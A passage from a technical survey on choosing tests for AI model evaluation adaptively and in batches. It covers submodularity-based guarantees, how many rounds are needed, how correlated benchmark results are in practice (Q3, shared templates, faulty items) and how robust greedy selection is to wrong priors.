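Ghuge and colleagues show that in this setting, with m skills in total, even the best fixed order can need more tests than an adaptive policy by a factor of order √m / log m. For arbitrary correlation, they can compute a fixed order that needs at most 4.642 times as many tests as the best fixed order, which may itself need far more than the best adaptive policy.

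Their factor of 2 for finding one failure under negative dependence does apply to a greedy rule, which runs the tasks in order of their initial failure probabilities without updating those probabilities. The negative dependence must still hold after any set of outcomes is known, so that a failure on one task never makes failures on the others more likely. The opposite happens when a weak model tends to fail everything, so the factor of 2 is unlikely to apply to a general benchmark.

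## Proofs about choosing tests in batches

Choosing each test only after seeing the previous result can be slow. If a software task takes a model an hour, 100 tasks in sequence take more than four days, while five rounds of 20 parallel tasks take five hours. But with rounds, the evaluator must choose each batch before seeing any of its results, and some of the tests will turn out to be unnecessary.

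In an invented example, a bank has 999 tasks in order of difficulty, and a model has one of 1,000 equally likely levels. A model at level 600 passes the 600 easiest tasks and fails the rest. An evaluator who chooses tasks one at a time can start in the middle, halve the range with each task and find the level within 10 tasks. An evaluator who must choose all the tasks in advance needs all 999, because only one task separates each level from the next. An evaluator who chooses in two batches needs at most 62 tasks, with 31 spread evenly through the bank and then 31 within the range that contains the model's level.

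One chance to react can also help an evaluator who is collecting failures. In the earlier example with families of near-duplicate tasks and a budget of 20 probes, greedy selection found 5 failures on average, and searching the families one task at a time found 16. With two rounds, the evaluator can try one task from each of six families, then use the other 14 probes on a family that produced a failure, or on unrelated tasks if none did, which finds 12.4 failures on average. *Efficient nonmyopic batch active search* proves a lower bound on the gap between sequential and batch policies for problems of this kind, so some loss is unavoidable in general.

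### Adding probes by their average gain

The quickest way to fill a batch is to take the probes with the largest expected gains, but these may be near-duplicates. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) points out that this method treats the queries in a batch as independent. In its illustration, all five selected queries lie close together, in the region where a single query would be most informative.

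In the four-profile example, probes A and B each rule out 0.50 of the prior probability on average. Together they identify the profile, which rules out 1 − (0.45² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.45²) = 0.59 on average. Adding their separate gains would incorrectly give 1.00.

Batch greedy selection corrects this by adding one probe at a time and allowing for the probes already in the batch. If ψ is the record so far and T is the unfinished batch, the score of a further probe e is

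E[ Δ(e | ψ and the outcomes of T) | ψ ],

its expected gain averaged over everything that T might show. Once A is in the batch, B scores only 0.09.

Suppose there is also a probe C, which the model passes with probability 0.3, independently of A and B. Alone, C has a gain of 0.42, so an evaluator who ranks probes by their individual gains picks A and B. Once A is in the batch, C scores 0.21, so batch greedy selection picks A and C.

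| Batch | Sum of single gains | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| A and C | 0.92 | 0.71 |

*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) applies the same rule to information gain and notes that filling one batch is an ordinary problem of choosing a set in advance. The older theorem for sets therefore applies. If the objective is monotone and submodular under every fixed realization, so is its average, and batch greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the gain of the best batch of the same size, however the outcomes are correlated. For an evaluator who counts failures, the best single batch is the set of tasks with the highest failure probabilities, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on correlation. Correlation makes this choice hard only when the batch's results will inform a later round.

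### The cost of ranking single gains

Recomputing every gain after each addition can take a lot of computation. *Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions* (Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk, 2021) analyzes an evaluator who adds the q tests with the largest individual gains, recomputes the gains, and then adds the next q. The objective depends only on which tests are selected, as in the Gaussian models where the answers don't affect the gains. It must never fall as tests are added, but it need not be submodular.

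Two ratios measure how far single gains can mislead:

- The submodularity ratio γ is the smallest possible value of the sum of single gains divided by the joint gain. It is low when tests are worth more together than apart.
- The supermodularity ratio σ is the smallest possible value of the joint gain divided by the sum of single gains. It is low when tests are redundant.

Let k be the total budget. From any point, the best k tests can add at most 1/γ times the sum of their single gains. The batch contains the q largest single gains, so its own sum is at least q/k of theirs, and its joint gain is at least σ times its own sum. Each batch therefore closes at least γσq/k of the remaining gap, and the whole selection achieves at least

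1 − (1 − γσq/k)^(k/q) ≥ 1 − exp(−γσ)

of the best value. With batches of one, σ is 1 and the formula reduces to an earlier bound for ordinary greedy selection, 1 − exp(−γ).

Suppose the objective is submodular, so γ is 1, and the evaluator runs 20 tests in batches of five. If the joint gain of a batch is always at least 0.59 of the sum of its tests' individual gains, as for A and B, the guarantee is 47%. If a batch could consist of five exact duplicates, σ is 0.2 and the guarantee drops to 19%, the same as for four tests chosen one at a time. An evaluator whose test bank is full of near-duplicates therefore needs the averaged scores.

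Averaging doesn't help either when tests are useful only together. The original and reworded questions each have an information gain of zero on their own, so γ is zero. An evaluator who scored every pair jointly would find them. Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk mention a 2016 method that selects the best whole batch this way. With 500 probes, scoring all 124,750 pairs is manageable, but there are about 255 billion batches of five.

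### Greedy batches and the best batches of the same size

Chen and Krause (2013), in *Near-optimal Batch Mode Active Learning and Adaptive Submodular Optimization*, proved a guarantee for a policy that greedily chooses batches of a fixed size r and adapts between them. Guarantees for a single batch don't cover such a policy. They compared the number of tests it needs to reach a goal with the number needed by the best policy that also uses batches of size r. According to Esfandiari and colleagues' summary, the ratio grows only with powers of logarithms. The guarantee requires the two stronger conditions that Golovin and Krause later used in their corrected theorem.

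In Chen and Krause's experiments, greedy batch selection outperformed the leading methods of the time at choosing which examples to label when training a classifier. They also tested it on choosing people in a social network, in stages, to spread influence. In some cases its total cost was competitive even with a fully sequential strategy's.

The theorem can't establish this in general, because it compares greedy selection only with other policies that choose tasks in batches. With 1,000 levels and a single batch of 999 tasks, greedy selection matches the best batch policy exactly but still needs about 100 times as many tasks as a sequential evaluator. Esfandiari and colleagues cite later work by Chen that compares the method with sequential policies, but the factor in that bound grows as a power of r.

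The objective in the labelling problem is essentially the same as the one for ruling out profiles. According to *Active Learning* (2020), a survey, the guarantee for greedy batches relies on the adaptive submodularity of that objective. The guarantee therefore has the same weakness when results are noisy. *Fast Rates in Pool-Based Batch Active Learning* (2022) objects that such theorems, when applied to labelling, assume error-free labels or ignore the computation needed to track the remaining possibilities.

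### Ending a batch when the results would matter

Esfandiari and colleagues let batch size vary. Their policy keeps adding the test with the highest average gain, and ends the batch when waiting for the results would improve the next choice enough.

1. Add the probe with the largest average gain to the batch.
2. Find the largest average gain of any further probe, chosen without seeing the outcomes of the batch.
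3. Find the average gain of an evaluator who could see those outcomes and then pick the best probe.
4. If the number from step 2 is at least 1 − ε times the number from step 3, go back to step 1.
5. Otherwise, run the batch, record the results and start a new one.

When A is in the batch, C is the best next probe whatever A's result. C's average gain is 0.21 whether the evaluator chooses it in advance or waits for that result, so C joins the batch. In the example with 1,000 levels, the best task after number 500 is number 750 if the model passes and number 250 if it fails. Choosing either one in advance gives an average gain of 0.125, half of the 0.25 available to an evaluator who waits. With any ε below one half, the batch therefore ends after one task, and the evaluator sees its result before choosing the next.

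If the objective is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, this policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e − ε times the value of the best sequential policy with the same budget. The proof treats each choice as approximately greedy because its average gain is at least 1 − ε times what a sequential greedy evaluator would get. With n probes and a budget of k, the policy can also stop after on the order of log n × log k rounds, with a total loss of 3ε.

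The limit on rounds follows from diminishing gains. When a batch ends, for each probe that might have come next, there is at least an ε/2 chance that its gain has fallen by ε/2 times the largest gain available before the batch. Each round therefore removes a share of the high-gain probes on average, and a probe's gain never rises after it falls. After about log n rounds, probably none of the original high-gain probes is left. After about log k repetitions of this process, the remaining gains are too small to matter.

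This theorem describes how the number of rounds grows, but it doesn't help with planning a normal evaluation. For 500 probes, a budget of 20 and ε = 0.1, the proof's explicit formula allows about 26,000 rounds, while running the probes one at a time takes only 20. The formula gives fewer rounds than running probes one at a time only when the budget exceeds about 100,000.

A similar policy reaches a fixed goal in on the order of log n × log(nQ/η) rounds. Its bound on the average number of probes is the sequential bound with the main term divided by 1 − ε. In the earlier example with a goal of 100 skills, an ε of 0.1 raises the bound from 120 probes to 133.

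### Problems that need many rounds

Esfandiari and colleagues also prove that no policy can guarantee a constant fraction of the best value if its number of rounds grows more slowly than log n. Their example, put in terms of tests, has families of tasks with sizes 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling each time. The evaluator wants to sample as many families as possible. All tasks look alike at first, but running one reveals which others belong to its family. A task has a gain of 1 until the evaluator has sampled its family and 0 afterwards, so the condition holds.

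With ten families, the bank has 1,023 tasks. An evaluator that chooses ten probes one at a time avoids every family it has already seen, so it samples all ten. A single batch of ten can only be drawn at random, and because half the tasks belong to the largest family, the batch reaches 3.7 families on average.

In larger versions, a batch of r tasks finds at most about log² r new families, so a policy with a fixed batch size can lose a factor of order r/log² r. With base-2 logarithms and constants ignored, this factor is about 2 for batches of 100 and 10 for batches of 1,000. But each extra family doubles the size of the bank, so an example with 100 families needs about 2^100 tasks. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a policy would lose this much on a real bank.

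The example depends on correlation, because all tasks in a family give the same information. *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna, 2018) cites a contrasting result for independent outcomes. With a fixed budget and a coverage objective, such as the number of skills demonstrated, the best single batch achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best adaptive policy's value.

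Independence gives much less protection to an evaluator who must reach a goal, such as demonstrating all 100 skills in a set. Suppose a broad task demonstrates 99 of them, with the missing one chosen at random, and 100 narrow tasks each demonstrate a different skill. A sequential evaluator needs only two tasks, the broad one and then the narrow one for the missing skill, while an evaluator who fixes the order in advance needs about 51 on average. Almost all the extra tasks are spent on the last skill, because a fixed order that starts with the broad task demonstrates at least 99 skills within two tasks.

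### Reaching a goal in a few rounds

For independent outcomes, Agarwal and colleagues proved that a policy with r rounds can reach a goal of Q at a cost within a factor of about Q^(1/r) of the best sequential policy's, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also proved that in some cases no policy with r rounds can do better than a factor of order Q^(1/r)/r³. *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2021) improved the upper bound to order Q^(1/r) × log Q, which no longer depends on the number of tests or their costs.

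They also covered correlated outcomes, provided that the evaluator can list all s realizations with a probability above zero. The factor is then of order

s^(1/r) × (log s + r log Q).

In each round, the evaluator scores a test by adding the probability that its result will rule out at least half of the remaining realizations to the expected share of the remaining distance to the goal that it will cover, then dividing the sum by the test's cost. The evaluator orders the tests by this score, averaging over the unseen results of tests already on the list. The round ends when the number of remaining realizations has fallen by a factor of s^(1/r) or the objective has reached the goal. With s = 1,000 realizations and r = 3 rounds, the number falls from 1,000 to below 100, then below 10, and then to one.

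The table compares the main terms of the two bounds with the example of 1,000 levels, where a sequential evaluator needs at most 10 tasks.

| Rounds r | Q^(1/r) for Q = 100 | s^(1/r) for s = 1,000 | Most tasks needed for 1,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 2 | 10 | 32 | 62 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 10 | 27 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 14 |

Most of the improvement comes from the second and third rounds. With on the order of log s rounds, a variant of the method reaches a factor of order log(sQ), which is nearly the best any efficient policy can guarantee, even one that chooses tests one at a time.

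Noise weakens the correlated bound because every pattern of errors counts as a separate realization. If 20 results can each be right or wrong, the number of realizations, s, grows by a factor of about a million, and s^(1/6) grows by a factor of about 10.

Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan prove that the dependence on s is unavoidable, using tests that point to other tests. In a small version, a model fails exactly one of 1,024 tasks, which are divided into 32 groups of 32. Five pointer tests give the number of the group containing that task, in binary. Each group also has five pointer tests of its own, and those in the right group give the number of the task. With three rounds, the evaluator finds the failure in 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 tests. With two rounds, the evaluator learns the group in the first and then has to run its tasks in a fixed order until one fails, which brings the average total to 21.5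 tests. With one round, the average is about 512.

### Changing the objective so that the condition holds

This problem isn't adaptive submodular as stated. The objective is 1 once the evaluator has found the failure and 0 before that. Each of the 1,024 tasks starts with a gain of 1/1,024, and the pointer tests raise the gain of the task that reveals the failure to 1. The pointer tests have no gain, so the ordinary greedy rule doesn't choose them.

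Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan note that Grammel and colleagues fixed this in 2016 by using a different objective. One such objective multiplies the distance to the goal by the prior probability of the realizations that remain possible, and measures how far this product has fallen. However correlated the outcomes are, it is adaptive submodular when the original objective is monotone and submodular in the outcomes seen. The product reaches zero only when the original objective reaches its goal, so the evaluator still stops at the right time.

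In the pointer example, the product starts at 1. The first pointer test halves the remaining probability, for a gain of 0.5, while trying one of the 1,024 tasks has a gain of about 0.002. The greedy rule therefore starts with nine useful pointer tests, which leave only two tasks that the model could fail. Trying one of these then has a larger gain than a tenth pointer test. The gain from trying a task has still fallen from 0.002 to 0.0015, as the condition requires, because the evaluator measures it in units of the original probability.

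The repair weakens the guarantee because it multiplies the smallest possible gap by p_min, the probability of the least likely realization. The ratio inside the logarithm therefore grows from Q to Q/p_min. Here it grows from 1 to 1,024, which raises the sequential bound of Al-Thani and colleagues from 4 to about 32 times the best cost. Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan's own method avoids p_min and has a guarantee for any number of rounds, whereas applying Esfandiari and colleagues' policy to the repaired objective gives a guarantee only when the number of rounds is roughly the square of a logarithm.

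### Ordered lists and parallel batches

In these theorems, a round is an ordered list of tests. The evaluator runs them one by one and stops when the round has achieved enough. This reduces replanning but not waiting time. In a parallel batch, by contrast, the evaluator has to decide in advance how many tests to run.

Agarwal and colleagues explain why testing in parallel batches can't always guarantee that the evaluator reaches the goal. Suppose the evaluator wants to find one failure, and the model has a 50% chance of failing each task, independently of the others. A batch of ten tasks has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of including at least one failure, but even a larger batch can't make a failure certain. If the evaluator must be certain of reaching the goal, the last round generally has to include every remaining test.

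Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan therefore allow a small probability p of missing the goal. The first conversion cuts each list off at r/p times its expected cost, where r is the number of rounds, and runs the tests before the cutoff in parallel. With six rounds and p = 5%, the cost bound grows by a factor of 120. The second conversion allows more rounds, 2r for independent outcomes and 4r for correlated ones. It cuts each list off at four times its expected cost, so each round succeeds with a probability of at least three quarters. The cost grows by a constant factor, and the chance of missing the goal shrinks exponentially with r.

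### Experiments with up to six or seven rounds

Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan tested the correlated method on the toxin database that Al-Thani and colleagues also used. When all questions cost the same, the method with three rounds came very close to the minimum number of yes/no questions any policy needs. When costs varied between 1 and 10, the total cost fell sharply over the first four rounds. They also generated problems with 10,000 realizations and 100 tests, and there the cost fell over about six rounds and then stopped improving.

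The experiments with independent outcomes used two social networks with about 1,000 members each. The task was to reach a fixed share of the members by selecting people who each influence a random subset of their contacts. Six or seven rounds lowered the cost by about 8% and did nearly as well as full adaptivity. The worst-case bound for one round allows a factor of several hundred on problems of this size, so these problems were far easier than the worst cases that determine the theorems' bounds.

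The answers in these experiments had no noise, and the evaluator knew the exact distribution of outcomes. The rounds were also ordered lists, so six parallel batches would have needed more tests than the reported figures suggest.

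## Measured correlations in AI test results, and what ignoring them does

The guarantees in the previous sections assume a known prior, but in practice the evaluator has to estimate it from earlier models' results, which are strongly correlated.

In Smola's data, two underlying dimensions account for 90% of the variance across the 57 subjects of MMLU. If the subjects were unrelated, that would take 52 dimensions. Eight dimensions account for the same share across 114 pooled benchmarks, and six do so across 56 tasks that test text-embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for uses such as search.

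Model size explains only part of the correlation between test results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.64 between the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Subtracting the performance predicted from each model's parameter count lowers the average to 0.48 and makes the correlation slightly negative for a few pairs of subtasks.

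These figures apply to an evaluator who knows nothing about the model. Any correlation breaks adaptive submodularity when the goal is to count passes or failures, so the condition fails for that goal on all of these benchmarks. For other goals, the correlation that remains once the model's ability is known matters more.

### Correlation that ability does not explain

The standard measure of residual correlation is Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. A model's residual on an item is its actual result minus the pass probability that IRT predicts. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across all models, and it should be near zero if the items share nothing except ability.

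*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports Q3 for five benchmarks, each with results from about 3,500 to 4,700 models. HellaSwag and WinoGrande test everyday reasoning, GSM8K tests school mathematics, ARC tests science, and TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions. The shares in the table use an adjusted Q3, which subtracts the benchmark's average Q3. The last column shows how many other items an average item would have a Q3 above 0.20 with, if the share holds throughout the benchmark.

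| Benchmark | Items | Average Q3 | Pairs above 0.20 | Linked items per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 3 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.8% | 8 |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 0.004 | 1.0% | 56 |
| ARC | 839 | 0.011 | 1.1% | 9 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 0.011 | 2.1% | 13 |

Li and colleagues conclude that conditional independence holds reasonably well, with exceptions that probably come from shared templates or topics. But even if only a small share of item pairs are dependent, every item can belong to at least one such pair. If ARC consisted entirely of families of ten near-duplicates, only 1.1% of its item pairs would be in the same family.

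The averages near zero are weak evidence too. The fitting procedure sets each model's ability so that its remainders roughly cancel, which pushes the average towards zero even if some items are strongly dependent. Li and colleagues had also dropped items whose results correlated only weakly with the total score, and these may be among the most likely to violate the assumption.

Luo and colleagues found clear residual dependence in BIG-Bench Hard, which was not among those five benchmarks. They extended IRT by placing every model and item on a two-dimensional map, where the closer a model is to an item, the more likely it is to answer correctly. Items with the same correct answer often ended up close together. On one logic task, a model got all 122 questions whose answer was "yes" right and all 128 whose answer was "no" wrong. Another model did the opposite.

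IRT gives both models about an even chance on each question, as if they were guessing, although a model's result on one "yes" question predicts its results on all the other questions. Each model's remainders have the same sign on questions with the same correct answer and opposite signs on questions with different answers, so the average would be close to zero here too.

Those two models are extreme cases. For more general evidence, Luo and colleagues hid a tenth of the results from 100 models and predicted them from the rest. Their baseline already allowed for each model's tendency to do better or worse on particular tasks and correct answers. Adding the map still reduced the prediction error (log loss) from 0.354 to 0.332, and the error fell in all ten repetitions.

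The dependence can change a ranking. Two models whose totals differed by 14 correct answers had different results on 2,158 of the 5,761 items. Many such differences would occur by chance, but excluding the part of the score associated with particular correct answers moved one model from 396th to 814th of 1,348 and the other from 344th to 97th.

Some of the dependence comes from how the evaluator scores answers. In a separate experiment with 18 models, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt the same and scored either the option's letter or its full text. Items with the same correct answer clustered more when the letter was scored than when the text was. A prior estimated under one scoring method may therefore be wrong under another.

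### Faulty items

Errors in the benchmarks are another source of dependence. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) assumed that one ability explains all results and that outcomes are otherwise independent. Under this assumption, better models are more likely to pass each item, so no two items can be negatively correlated. They flagged items that broke this rule or fitted poorly with the total score, and had experts check them. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged items had real flaws, such as ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key or faulty grading. But sound items that need different skills can also be negatively correlated, so a negative correlation doesn't prove that an item is flawed.

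Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for items that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones. They found 874 among about 19,000 items from seven benchmarks. A panel of strong AI models judged 81% of the 874 to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer, though the panel's judgments may be wrong.

On such an item, a failure is evidence that the model is strong, so an evaluator who trusts the answer key updates in the wrong direction. The errors also come in groups. Land and Bikel traced many to mechanical labelling rules and to mistakes in older datasets that newer benchmarks had copied, sometimes into many variants of the same question. This grouping violates the ECED theorem's assumption that noise on one test is independent of noise on another.

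### Questions built from the same source

Many benchmarks generate several questions from one template, document or code repository. The intraclass correlation measures how similar a model's results are within each of these groups of questions. It is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if the model always gets every question in a group right or every question wrong.

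Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated the within-group correlation at about 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. That estimate comes from a single small model. For SWE-bench Verified, where the groups are 12 software repositories, the median correlation across 129 AI systems was only 0.034. It fell to 0.012 after Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, so difficulty accounted for much of the apparent effect of the repository.

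*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is at the other extreme. It builds about 45 questions from each rule, and the correlation between questions from the same rule averages 0.90 over 30 models. How much an evaluator can learn from knowing that two questions share a source therefore ranges from almost nothing to a great deal, depending on the benchmark.

### What earlier models cannot show about a new one

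A correlation between two test items describes a population of models. It can't be measured on one new model, which gives only a single pass or failure on each item. Suppose two items gave matching results for all of 1,000 earlier models. If the new model is a random draw from the same population, the chance that its results on the two items differ is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The earlier results give no such limit for a model trained in a new way.

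The 1,000 models on a public leaderboard are also not 1,000 independent draws, since many are variants of the same few base models. In one of Li and colleagues' datasets, 321 of 3,617 models came from a single family. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that the correlation between any two models' records of correct answers was below 0.8.

The age of the earlier models also matters. When Li and colleagues fitted their item parameters to models released before May 2024 and tested later models, the average error in estimated ability was about 50% higher than with a random split, compared with 8% higher when they withheld one model family.

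Some datasets have too few scores to estimate correlations reliably. Smola examined a collection of 83 models and 49 benchmarks in which two thirds of the scores were missing. The estimated correlations implied that five selected benchmarks would explain 76% of the variance in the others. But for models left out of the estimation, the resulting predictions were worse than using each benchmark's average score. For MMLU, which had thousands of complete records, the implied and actual shares of variance explained were both 92%.

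A correlation estimate that is good for a typical model can be wrong for a particular one. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation within repositories ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 over the middle 90% of systems. Qiu therefore recommends planning with the value from earlier systems and re-estimating it from the new system's results.

### Overcounting dependent probes

Suppose strong models pass each probe 80% of the time and weak ones 40%, so a pass doubles the odds that a model is strong. If the odds start even, ten passes raise them to 1,024 to 1 when the probes are independent given the model's strength. If the ten probes are copies of a single probe, the last nine add nothing and the odds are 2 to 1. An evaluator who wrongly assumes independence is 99.9% sure that the model is strong, even though a third of the models with these results are weak.

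The same mistake affects which probes the greedy rule selects. Suppose the evaluator in this example can choose between the ten copies and ten independent probes that strong models pass 75% of the time and weak models 45%. Each copy looks more informative than any independent probe, and under the false prior it still does after the evaluator has run the other copies, so the greedy rule runs all ten. The evaluator expects 91% of verdicts to be correct, but only 70% are. With the independent probes, 84% would have been correct.

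For estimating an average score, statisticians convert dependent probes into an effective number of independent ones. If n probes come in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ within each group and none between groups, the effective number is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Twenty probes in two groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, count as 20/5.5, or about 3.6, independent probes. Adding more probes to the same two groups could never raise this above 4, because a group with correlation ρ counts as at most 1/ρ independent probes, which is 2 here. Even with a correlation of 0.2, ten probes from one group count as fewer than four.

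Repeated judgments by an AI model can be highly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that when a model rated the same item ten times on one benchmark, the ten ratings provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic to test how correlated results affect confidence intervals. When each problem came from a different template, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, this rose to 9.2 points. The usual 95% interval assumes independence, so it hardly widened and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

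Because of correlated outcomes, DiagnosticIQ is only about as informative as 130 independent questions. Accounting for the correlation widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to separate the top three frontier models. The effect is milder for tasks that share a repository. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two repositories are about as informative as 26 drawn at random.

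In Qiu's results, the simple formula underestimated the increase in spread on GSM-Symbolic by up to 21% because it ignored that the templates were drawn without replacement from a small pool. A version that included this predicted an increase by a factor of 3.49, against a measured 3.52. An evaluator also cannot tell how much sources differ from results on only a few of them. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, intervals based on resampling whole repositories never contained the true score, while intervals widened with data from earlier systems contained it about 95% of the time. An evaluator faces the same problem when the greedy rule selects tasks from only one family.

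The effective number is an approximation for the variance of an average. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using it in a probability calculation is only a heuristic. Suppose ten probes have a correlation of 0.5 given the model's strength, and the model passes them all. Their effective number is 1.8, which gives odds of about 3.5 to 1 that the model is strong. If the probes are exact copies half the time and independent otherwise, the correct odds are 2.3 to 1. If each model has its own pass rate for the group, drawn from a beta distribution, the correct odds are 4.8 to 1. All three calculations use the same pairwise correlation, so an evaluator who needs odds has to model the joint distribution of the whole group's results.

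### Guarantees for a wrong prior

Golovin and Krause give a condition under which greedy selection keeps a guarantee despite a wrong prior. Let p(φ) be the true probability of a realization φ and p′(φ) the assumed one. There must be constants c and d such that

c × p(φ) ≤ p′(φ) ≤ d × p(φ)

for every realization. The expected gain of a probe is an average over realizations, so these limits carry over from probabilities to gains. Rescaling after each result doesn't affect the choice. If no probe can lower the objective, the chosen probe therefore always has at least c/d of the largest true gain.

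With α = d/c, the earlier bound for approximately greedy choices guarantees at least 1 − exp(−1/α) of the best value if the objective meets the two basic conditions under the true prior. If every assumed probability is between half and twice the true one, α is 4 and the guarantee is about 22% of the best value.

Because the condition applies to whole realizations, small errors on individual probes multiply. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of passing each of 20 independent probes, but the evaluator assumes 50%. The assumed probability of passing all 20 is then too low by a factor of 6.7, and the assumed probability of failing all 20 is too high by a factor of 8.2. That makes α about 55 and the guarantee less than 2%.

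A false assumption of independence can remove the guarantee entirely. Suppose half of all models pass ten probes and the other half fail all ten, but the evaluator assumes the results are ten independent coin flips. The evaluator gives each of the 1,022 mixed results a probability of 1/1,024. Their true probability is zero, so no finite d satisfies 1/1,024 ≤ d × 0. If 1% of models' results are in fact independent coin flips, α is finite but about 50,000, and the guarantee is only 0.002%.

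The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so greedy selection can still do well without it. If the evaluator in this example is counting passes, the wrong prior does no harm, because the probes are interchangeable. But the evaluator who chose ten copies over ten independent probes lost accuracy.

Cuong, Ye and Lee (2016), in *Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification*, prove a guarantee that tolerates a true probability of zero. They add up the absolute differences between the assumed and true probabilities over all realizations, which gives a distance between 0 and 2. For ruling out realizations without noise, the greedy rule achieves at least

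0.63 × (best value) − 3.26 × (distance).

Suppose the evaluator assumes that every model either passes all ten probes or fails them all, but 1% of models actually pass each probe independently with probability 1/2. Golovin and Krause's condition fails again, because the assumed probability of a mixed result is zero. The distance is 0.02, so the loss is at most 0.065. If the evaluator instead assumes independence when all the probes actually pass or fail together, the distance is 1.996. This bound then guarantees nothing, as it does whenever the distance is above about 0.19, because the best value can't exceed 1.

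The result requires an objective that changes gradually as the prior changes. Cuong and colleagues construct an objective without this property and show that even the best policy for a prior arbitrarily close to the true one can then perform arbitrarily badly.

They also suggest averaging several plausible priors. An evaluator who gives equal weight to exact copying and to independence gets odds of 2.3 to 1 after ten passes in the earlier example, close to the correct 2 to 1 for copies. A single failure among the passes would rule out copying and restore the calculation for independent probes. If the probes are independent, odds of 2.3 to 1 are much too low, since ten passes would justify 1,024 to 1. In experiments by Cuong and colleagues, an equal mixture of priors performed reasonably well.

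### Selecting for the worst case

An evaluator who doesn't trust any prior can select probes without one. *Adaptive Maximization of Pointwise Submodular Functions With Budget Constraint* (Cuong and Xu, 2016) studies a greedy rule that scores each probe by its smallest possible gain over all outcomes. The goal is to maximize the final value in the worst-case realization.

The theory requires an objective that is monotone and submodular for every fixed realization and depends only on the probes run and their outcomes. Every combination of outcomes must also be possible. If all probes use the same amount of resources, the rule then reaches at least 63% of the best value any policy can guarantee.

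With this protection, an evaluator may learn much less from the same number of probes. Suppose a test of one skill settles whether the model has it, whatever the result. A task that needs five skills shows that the model has all five if it passes, but a failure settles nothing. If no two probes share a skill, the worst-case rule selects the single-skill tests and settles ten skills with ten probes. If models pass the five-skill tasks 90% of the time, ten of those would settle 45 skills on average, however the results are correlated. If the evaluator counts passes instead, every probe that the model might fail has a worst-case gain of zero, so the rule can't rank those probes.

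Cuong and Xu show that when tests have unequal costs, choosing by worst-case gain can do arbitrarily badly, and so can choosing by worst-case gain per unit of cost. The better of the two rules always reaches at least 32% of the best value, but the evaluator usually can't tell in advance which one that is. They propose spending half the budget on each rule, which guarantees 32% of what the best policy could achieve with half the budget.

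Dependence is still a problem without probabilities, because the theorem requires every combination of outcomes to be possible. *Worst-Case Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) gives a counterexample that carries over to AI tests. An evaluator wants to see one pass. The model will pass exactly one of two tasks that cost 1 each, but the evaluator doesn't know which, and it always passes a third task that costs 100. Each of the first two tasks has a worst-case gain of zero, so the rule runs the third, although running the first two would guarantee a pass at a total cost of 2.

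*Robust Adaptive Submodular Maximization* (2021) instead requires that a probe's worst-case gain never rise as results come in. The worst-case rule then reaches at least half the best value for a fixed number of probes. The example with two cheap tasks violates this condition because a failure on one raises the worst-case gain of the other from 0 to 1.

### Probes that change later answers

All these results assume a fixed realization, meaning that each probe's outcome does not depend on which other probes the evaluator runs. Golovin and Krause note that adaptive submodularity does not directly cover problems where selecting a probe can change the realization.

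This can happen when probes share a session. A worked solution that stays in the conversation may help the model with the next question, and an agent that edits a file may make a later task easier or impossible. Suppose a model passes probe A 50% of the time and probe B 60% of the time in fresh sessions, but passes B 90% of the time after working on A, whether or not it passed A. Working on B doesn't affect A. The greedy rule starts with B and averages 1.1 passes, while starting with A averages 1.4.

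The proofs fail here at an early step, where the evaluator runs the best policy after the greedy probes. If those probes have changed the later answers, the best policy no longer gets the outcomes it would have gotten if run alone.

An evaluator can test whether running A changes the answer to B, which is different from the two results being correlated. Correlation makes B's pass probability depend on A's result, but it leaves the average over A's possible results unchanged. So if B's overall pass rate in many sessions that begin with A differs from its rate in fresh sessions by more than chance allows, running A changes the answer to B.

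Li and colleagues point out that language models, unlike human test-takers, don't get tired or improve with practice. This is a reasonable assumption for a model with fixed parameters if every item starts from the same state, including any files or tools the model can change.

If the evaluator wants to know how a model behaves over a long session, restarting between probes would remove the behaviour being studied. The evaluator could treat each whole session as a single probe, but ten questions would then give 3.6 million possible probes, one for each order. The evaluator could instead plan for how each probe affects the next, but this is a more general problem, and the greedy guarantees do not apply to it.

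## Replay experiments on test sets chosen in advance

The simplest alternative to adaptive testing is to choose one set of tests in advance and run it on every new model. Adaptive selection is worth its extra delay only if it beats a well-chosen fixed set.

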